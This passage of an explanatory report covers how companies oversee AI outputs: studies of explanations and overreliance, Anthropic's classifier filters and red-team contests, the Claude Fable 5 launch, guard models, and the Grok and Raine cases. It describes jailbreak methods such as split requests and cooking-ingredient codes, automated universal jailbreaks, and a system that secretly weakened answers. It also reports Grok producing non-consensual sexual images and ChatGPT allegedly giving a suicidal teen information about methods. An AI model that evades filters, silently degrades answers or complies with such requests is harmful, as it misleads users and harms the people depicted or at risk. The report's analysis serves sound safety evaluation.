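| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
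| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. But people who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. They did about as well as the others, so they may have saved time without losing accuracy. If the explanation were misleading and the evidence longer, skipping some of the evidence could lead to mistakes.

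Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the model successfully whether or not they saw an explanation. Their experiment can't establish this because every group had the evidence. Participants also accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so their success was modest.

The study gives better evidence on whether convenience leads people to check sources. In earlier experiments, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside websites. In this study, the documents were on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. The tasks differed, so convenience may not explain the whole gap, but putting the evidence beside the answer would cost a company little.

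### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with a model to people alone and to the model alone. To put different tasks on one scale, it used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

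People working with a model did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Including explanations with the model's output made no significant difference.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the model was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with the model alone (g = −0.54). One research group found both patterns with the same experimental design:

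| Task | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the model. This would also account for why explanations help so little. Someone who can't recognise a fake review probably can't tell when the model gives a bad reason for calling one fake. The problem should grow as models improve, because the person checking the output will more often be worse at the task than the model.

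Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Typical participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

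The idea is plausible, since people have to find out about mistakes to learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany them. But Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another. Feedback is also hard to get in some jobs. A loan officer, for example, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

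### When explanations reduce overreliance

Some types of explanation can help even if explanations don't help on average. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, highlighting the suggested route reduced overreliance. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a hard maze, but it saves little work in an easy one.

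On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Raees and Papangelis give the example of an email to one's boss, which most people would check more carefully than a judgement about the mood of a tweet. An explanation therefore helps most when it makes checking easy. For example, a loan officer can verify "two late payments, on page 4 of the bank statement" in seconds, but she has nothing to look up if the explanation is "elevated risk pattern".

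Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance, along with getting a second opinion. In the same review, explanations that showed similar examples or listed important variables had no clear effect. But cognitive forcing is unpopular. In one experiment cited by Afroogh and colleagues, people handled wrong predictions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction could easily reject an effective one.

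The content of an explanation can also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice when a model was wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which overreliance fell when the system highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the most effective support depended on the task. It recommends measuring how well people recover from the model's errors as well as how confident they feel.

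All of this assumes that people are allowed to act on their doubts, which is the least studied condition. Participants in experiments can freely overrule the model. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations that treat AI as authoritative encourage overreliance, because staff conclude that oversight is unnecessary or impossible. Even an excellent explanation may change few decisions if a loan officer must justify in writing each departure from the model's recommendation, but not each decision to follow it.

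### Should verification replace explanation?

Afroogh and more than 40 co-authors argue that companies should stop offering users post-hoc explanations of opaque models. They propose that qualified experts instead test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify the model for particular uses and keep records of how it performs. They compare this to the use of paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

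The logical part of the argument proves too much. It starts from Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would replace the model. It then adds that an imperfect explanation needs another to cover what it leaves out, and so on without end. By that reasoning, a street map would need a second map of what it omits, but a visitor can find the station with the first map alone.

The paper also overstates some of its evidence. It reports that a biased model with explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, but omits that the same model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. The drop therefore came from the biased model, and adding explanations didn't prevent it.

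The practical case for verification is much stronger. Testing the biased model on patients over 80 with known diagnoses would have exposed its fault before any clinician saw it, without anyone having to interpret a heatmap. Afroogh and colleagues admit that expert review can be slow, that experts have biases, that powerful interests may capture the process, and that some people will have no access to a certified expert.

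A larger problem is that verification only measures how a model performs overall. A credit model that is right about 95% of applicants could pass any reasonable test and still be wrong about Ana. To contest the refusal, she needs to know what it was based on. She can also use an explanation better than a loan officer can, because she knows her own finances and has a strong reason to check. If the lender wrongly says she missed a payment in March, she can produce the receipt. This makes faithfulness even more important, since an explanation that misstates the model's reason would lead her to correct the wrong thing.

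Explanations are also useful to developers, as Afroogh and colleagues accept. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Researchers who examined how it worked found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The pattern was real, but the model could misjudge patients' chances if visiting habits changed or if another hospital recorded visits differently. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking for variables like race or age that have a suspiciously large influence across many cases, but warns that the same variables may drive both right and wrong predictions. A developer who suspects such a variable can remove it, retrain the model and measure the difference, which a doctor reading a single prediction can't do.

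## Filters that block dangerous requests and answers

Explanations are meant to help people notice a model's mistakes, but they don't help when the user wants the harmful answer. For those cases companies use output filters, which are programs, separate from the model, that check its answers and can block them before the user sees them.

An output filter is a separate program from the model, so a jailbreak that overcomes the model's training to refuse does not switch the filter off. An input filter is also separate, but it reads only the request and has to predict whether the answer will be harmful, while an output filter can check the answer itself. For example, a question about how nerve agents affect the body might lead to first-aid advice or to information that could help someone cause harm.

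### Training a classifier from written rules

A filter has to learn from examples, but real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare and risky to collect. Anthropic therefore has a language model write artificial ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. Anthropic's rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.
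2. A language model uses the rules to write a large number of requests and answers, some allowed and some not. The developer knows which rule each example came from, so nobody has to label it by hand.
3. The developer varies the examples and adds many harmless ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry.
4. The developer fine-tunes a fairly small language model to predict the labels.
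5. The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks.

For the last step, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) often chose the score at which a classifier would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This makes comparisons between classifiers fair, because each one blocks the same share of ordinary conversations.

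With this method, a company that changes a rule can generate new examples and retrain the classifier within weeks. But artificial examples may not closely resemble real conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that more realistic training data could improve the classifiers.

### Why the question matters

Anthropic's first system, from 2025, used one classifier that checked only requests and another that checked only answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation by splitting a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or by having the model disguise its answer.

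A user can set up a code in which cooking ingredients stand for chemicals. An answer in this code looks like a recipe, so a classifier that checks only the answer has no basis for blocking it. Someone who had also read the question would recognize the chemical instructions.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It checks the request, then keeps checking as the model writes, a few tokens at a time. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often as in the older design. However, the new classifier used about 50% more computing power because a larger model now had to process every answer.

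Disguising a request or answer also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two disguises worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could invent one that barely lowers the model's score.

### A cheap check followed by a better one

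Constitutional Classifiers++ saves computing power by checking every exchange with a probe, which reads activations the guarded model has already computed. A separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

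Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those sentences would also block harmless answers that begin the same way. The researchers made two changes to deal with this.

The probe gives every token a score z, where a positive number means "probably harmful". During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off the filter. If one token scores 10 and each of the other 15 scores −2, the average is −1.25 and the passage counts as harmless.

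They also give each position t in the text a different weight in training:

weight of t = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ)

Here z̄ is the averaged score, and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Suppose a harmful answer has averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%, so training concentrates on the part that looks harmful rather than the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives most of the weight to any confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

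If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a combined score above zero. An exchange with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 gets 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the user receives the answer. If the classifier score were 1 instead, the combined score would be 1.55 and the system would refuse.

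The probe and the separate classifier work better together because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the combination clearly did better than either alone. The probe did almost as well as the classifier, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The researchers chose the best weights for the combination using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

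According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter, but its first stage checks for a sensitive topic such as biology. Anthropic's probe checks for harmful exchanges, so it can in principle let ordinary biology questions through without a second check.

### One million exchanges

Anthropic tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a filter records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. For one million exchanges, that means:

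| Result | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Passed by the probe | 945,000 |
| Sent to the second stage | 55,000 |
| Of those, passed | 54,500 |
| Of those, refused | 500 |

The company therefore answered more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged. If it had refused them all, it would have turned away 110 times as many people.

Because harmful requests are so rare, most of the 500 refusals are probably mistakes. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one harmful request in 100,000, at least 490 of them would be mistakes. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. It actually covers all queries, but the difference is tiny.

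The larger uncertainty is in the first row. If the probe passes a harmful exchange, the second classifier never checks it. If the probe caught 95% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch only about 90%. These percentages are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones from live traffic without knowing which exchanges were harmful.

### Results of 1,700 hours of attacks

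To measure what the filters missed, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. The attackers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted if it covered at least half as many of those points as an unprotected model's answer did.

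The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it works on all eight. After an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers had found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing power (old design = 100) |
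|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system has the best record, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the most robust. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Finding one would not be at all unusual at the rate of the two separate classifiers in sequence. The evidence that judging questions and answers together helps is somewhat stronger, since the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts.

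The contests also differed. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave attackers practice questions with marking guides. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier, so the changes don't obviously favour the new system.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention that ordinary software bugs sometimes created ways around the filter during development. Classifier scores can't show this problem, so a company has to test the whole product, including the connections between the model and its classifiers.

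### Tests by government institutes

A company that tests its filters only through a contest with a reward can overestimate how strong they are. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the version with two separate classifiers, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested versions of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses they found in early versions. The company could patch some of these. A more sophisticated universal jailbreak exposed a problem with the filters' design, which the company reworked instead of just blocking that attack.

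In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its new system, the UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation matters because filters work partly by making attacks slow and expensive. If a program can do what used to take a skilled person 30 hours, a filter delays attackers less than the contest results suggest. The company can respond by watching for unusual numbers of blocked requests from one account, a safeguard separate from the filter.

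The filters still help, because an attack that takes expert help and weeks of work is much less of a threat than one that anyone can carry out by copying a prompt from a forum. But failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists.

### Comparing refusals and computing power

Anthropic says the new system cut wrongful refusals by 87%, from 0.38% in the first version to 0.05%. But according to the table, when the researchers rebuilt the old design and measured it on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, so the final system improves on it by about a third. The rest of the 87% must come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds or traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

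The figures for computing power look contradictory but fit together. The paper's 3.5% is a share of what the old filter used. The old filter added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, so the new one should add about

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%,

which agrees with the company's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The paper also advertises a 40-fold reduction, but this compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which was more expensive than the old design.

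Most of the reduction in compute comes from the cascade. Suppose the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it reads. In the version with two separate classifiers, the first used about a third as much and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the average is 0.055 units, or about one-eighth as much, as the paper reports.

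### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic faced a harder version of this trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations could use. To make Fable 5 safe for everyone else, Anthropic gave it much stricter filters and blocked almost all questions about biology.

In most cases, the system handed a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, this fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. If the filter flagged a student's innocent question about cells, the student still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The fallback makes false positives less harmful, so the company can tolerate more of them.

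A fallback protects only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task, so the company has to check this again whenever it upgrades that model. By August, Claude Opus 5 had become Fable 5's new fallback for biology. A sudden change of model can also disrupt long tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

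Anthropic set the filter to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. This guards against jailbreaks as well as ordinary errors. If a jailbreak gets a request slightly past the boundary, the attacker may only reach material in the margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic later said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

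### Hidden limits and their reversal

Anthropic also didn't want others to use Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, so when the system detected such a request, it weakened the answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this only in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which said the intervention was "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

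That is 300 exchanges in a million, fewer than the 500 that Constitutional Classifiers++ would refuse. But researchers and developers were furious, including some who usually agree with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage".

The critics had a good point about hidden limits, even if the company is entitled to restrict such work. Every filter makes mistakes. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another product, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may trust it. If a researcher's harmless experiment failed on Fable 5's advice, the researcher couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or a filter had misfired. Hidden limits also make the filter harder to improve, because users can't report false positives they don't know about.

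Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within 48 hours. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, a request that triggers any of the three filters (biology, computer security or frontier model development) now leads to a visible fallback.

### A suspension and a stricter filter

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write exploit code. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

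Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This result is good evidence about that technique but little evidence about others. The company also admitted that the new classifier, the first change to its computer security filters after launch, flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

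Anthropic later explained which security tasks the filter is supposed to block. It sorts them into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a security test | Block, until the company can identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
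| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The two middle categories are difficult because a company's security tester and a criminal can send the same request. Even a better classifier can't distinguish them when the text of the conversation is identical. The developer has to know who is asking, which is why Anthropic offers less restricted models to organisations it has vetted.

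The company also proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing abilities scores 0, regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

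This is a sensible way to decide which problems to fix first. But it also means a filter's record can appear to improve just because rival models catch up, even if the filter still lets through the same answers.

### Fewer fallbacks from August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked outside experts and colleagues for comments, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

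The system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less. A researcher developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and no rule based only on the content of a request will reliably distinguish that work from preparations for an attack. Anthropic plans to give such researchers access through verification programmes.

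Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, apparently the August figure again, and about 60% fewer interventions per session in computer security for some users. Part of the second reduction comes from a rule change. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 is allowed to do some searching for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not. Requests the company now permits no longer count as blocks, but blocking them earlier wasn't necessarily a classifier error.

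On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delayed some planned launches. In June, by contrast, the company had released a model early and accepted a great many false positives.

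### Did fewer false positives mean more misses?

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the score at which a filter blocks, but this usually lets more harmful requests through. Training a classifier to tell harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says that its August classifier is better at this, but the company also moved the boundary so that the filter now allows much of what it used to block as a safety margin. Together, these changes could make the filter miss either more or fewer harmful requests.

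Anthropic says it checked that the retrained filter still "generally" blocks harmful requests and dual-use biology research, but it gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether the new filter misses more than the old one. For example, if the old filter caught 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one caught 980, both would "generally" block such requests, even though the number of misses had doubled from 10 to 20.

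To answer the question, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including attempted jailbreaks, and publish both miss rates, which it could do without revealing the requests. Telling attackers how often they can expect to succeed may carry some risk, but the company already publishes such figures for Constitutional Classifiers++.

Independent tests help only a little. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated attack tool on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and some bypasses still worked, so the protection isn't complete. But isolating the effect of the August change would require comparing the two biology classifiers on the same model, which only Anthropic can easily do.

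The November pause doesn't prove that misses increased either. Amodei was describing the standard needed for more capable models, and the same miss rate is more dangerous when a model can do more. Still, his statement makes it harder to assume that the loosened filters provided much more protection than needed.

Commercial pressure is another reason to want the figures. Users notice immediately when a filter blocks a harmless request. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. When a filter misses a dangerous request or answer, nobody notices unless someone uses the answer to do harm and investigators trace the harm back to it. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its filters, even if its staff take the risk seriously.

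### Guard models that anyone can download

Most companies that build products on AI models can't train a filter like Anthropic's. They can instead use a guard model, an open-weight classifier that labels requests, answers or both.

Guard models differ mainly in who decides what counts as harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 comes with a standard list of hazards, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. Google's original ShieldGemma covers only four broad kinds of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead applies a policy written by the company that uses it. A company with unusual rules therefore doesn't have to retrain the model, but reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power than assigning a fixed label. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so a children's app can block controversial material while a news archive allows it.

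Guard models also differ in the languages they cover. Meta lists eight for Llama Guard 3, and in Meta's own tests it did about as well in French as in English but worst in Thai. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard. Guard models tend to be less accurate in languages with little training text, so they may not protect equally well in every language listed. The developers test on different examples and define harm differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.

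A company that serves customers in several languages should measure false positives and misses separately in each one. In a made-up example, a guard model catches 95% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Thai, and 90% of harmful requests are in English, with the rest in Thai. The average is 92.5%, which looks fine, but a harmful request in Thai is six times as likely to get through as one in English. Anyone who can use a translation program could exploit the difference. Translating every request into English before filtering is one remedy, although translation can lose slang and other clues to what the user means.

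## Managing sexual images, self-harm conversations and false statements

A filter allows or blocks a single request or answer, often without the information needed to tell whether it is harmful, such as whether the woman in a photograph agreed to an edit. Companies also manage outputs by choosing which features to offer and to whom, warning users, passing some cases to a person, correcting mistakes, and closing the accounts of people who abuse the product.

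### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can use it in an app, on a website, or by mentioning its account on X, which replies publicly. In summer 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais (2026) in Euronews. In late December, X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and the account posted the results. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

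*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that Grok's account posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, had already examined images from the last days of December.

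| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to early January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |

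The results differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women, and the CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, not far from the Times's average of 200,000.

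The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum and some pictures of children in swimwear may have been legal. Even if only a tenth were illegal, Grok would have published more than 2,000 illegal images.

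None of the groups could measure consent directly. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of users who called on Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images.

### Did X's restrictions hold?

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing, and that it would add restrictions in places where such images are illegal. The limits on the account did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

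Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules seemed to make little difference on the separate Grok chatbot. Nine Reuters reporters gave it photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images* in the Irish Examiner. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

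In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. When Grok didn't comply, it returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. Its other failures to comply included generic errors and pictures of different people, so some of them may not have been the result of safeguards. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test didn't cover how Grok would have handled those requests.

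Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

### The controls X could have used

X had unusually good control over these images because Grok's own account published them, so X could have checked each one before posting it. It could have recognised most of them with existing tools, since outsiders used such tools to recognise them afterwards. The Times sorted half a million images with two AI models. Bouchaud used a small commercial model from Google, and a manual check of 100 images supported its results.

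| Available control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the feature | xAI offered a mode for adult content and let users edit photographs of real people |
| Letting only the person who posted a photograph edit it | Other users could edit it in a reply |
| Filtering requests | Grok carried out openly sexual requests, including some about teenagers |
| Staff oversight | The safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 |
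| Prompt removal | On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up |

The staffing figure comes from internal documents that Vergnolle cites, and the removal figure comes from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Engadget also reports that people with a direct link could still open some images after X had removed the posts, so deleting a post has to include deleting the image file.

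The simplest of these measures would have been to let only the original poster edit a photograph, since X has a record of who posted each one and wouldn't have needed to judge whether a picture was sexual. But someone could have posted a photograph of a classmate themselves and then edited it. To prevent that, the company would need to filter both the request and the finished image.

### Slow enforcement

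The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It found a gap in X's age checks for pornography, which was not directly connected with the reports about Grok. X fixed the gap, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

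Ofcom's powers are also limited because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover image generation by the standalone Grok service, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X could therefore satisfy the regulator by removing sexual images from public posts while the same model kept making them in private.

The European Union has two relevant laws. Under the first, the Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission announced a formal investigation of Grok and of the systems that recommend posts on X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still pending in early December. Vergnolle points out that X had submitted three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them.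 In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk.

The second law is the AI Act, which has banned AI "nudification" since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The ban covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The safety-measures requirement matters most for general-purpose products like Grok, because their makers can say they built them for other purposes.

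Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the rules it already had. She is right about the delay, but the ban does add something, because the Digital Services Act regulates platforms and a company can offer an undressing tool without running one. Financial risk may also have some effect on companies before any regulator acts. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at over €460 million when it prepared to go public.

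### Messages flagged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The harm in sexual images of real people can be seen in each image, but the danger in a conversation about suicide may become clear only over weeks. A refusal can also do harm if it leaves someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

Companies usually start with a classifier that scores each message for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. A lawsuit against OpenAI contains unusually detailed claims about the scores given to one user's messages.

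Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's system scored every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with a probability above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, and that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods.

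OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). These points don't address the allegation about the flags, and a chatbot that repeatedly directs a user to help can still give dangerous answers in between.

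The parents also argue that OpenAI could have intervened, since ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted text. Their example, in which ChatGPT refused to provide a book, supports the claim that the company could have had the model refuse every request about methods while it went on talking to Adam about how he felt. It is weaker support for the claim that the company could have had the model end the conversation, because refusing a request is different from ending a conversation.

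### Why long conversations are harder

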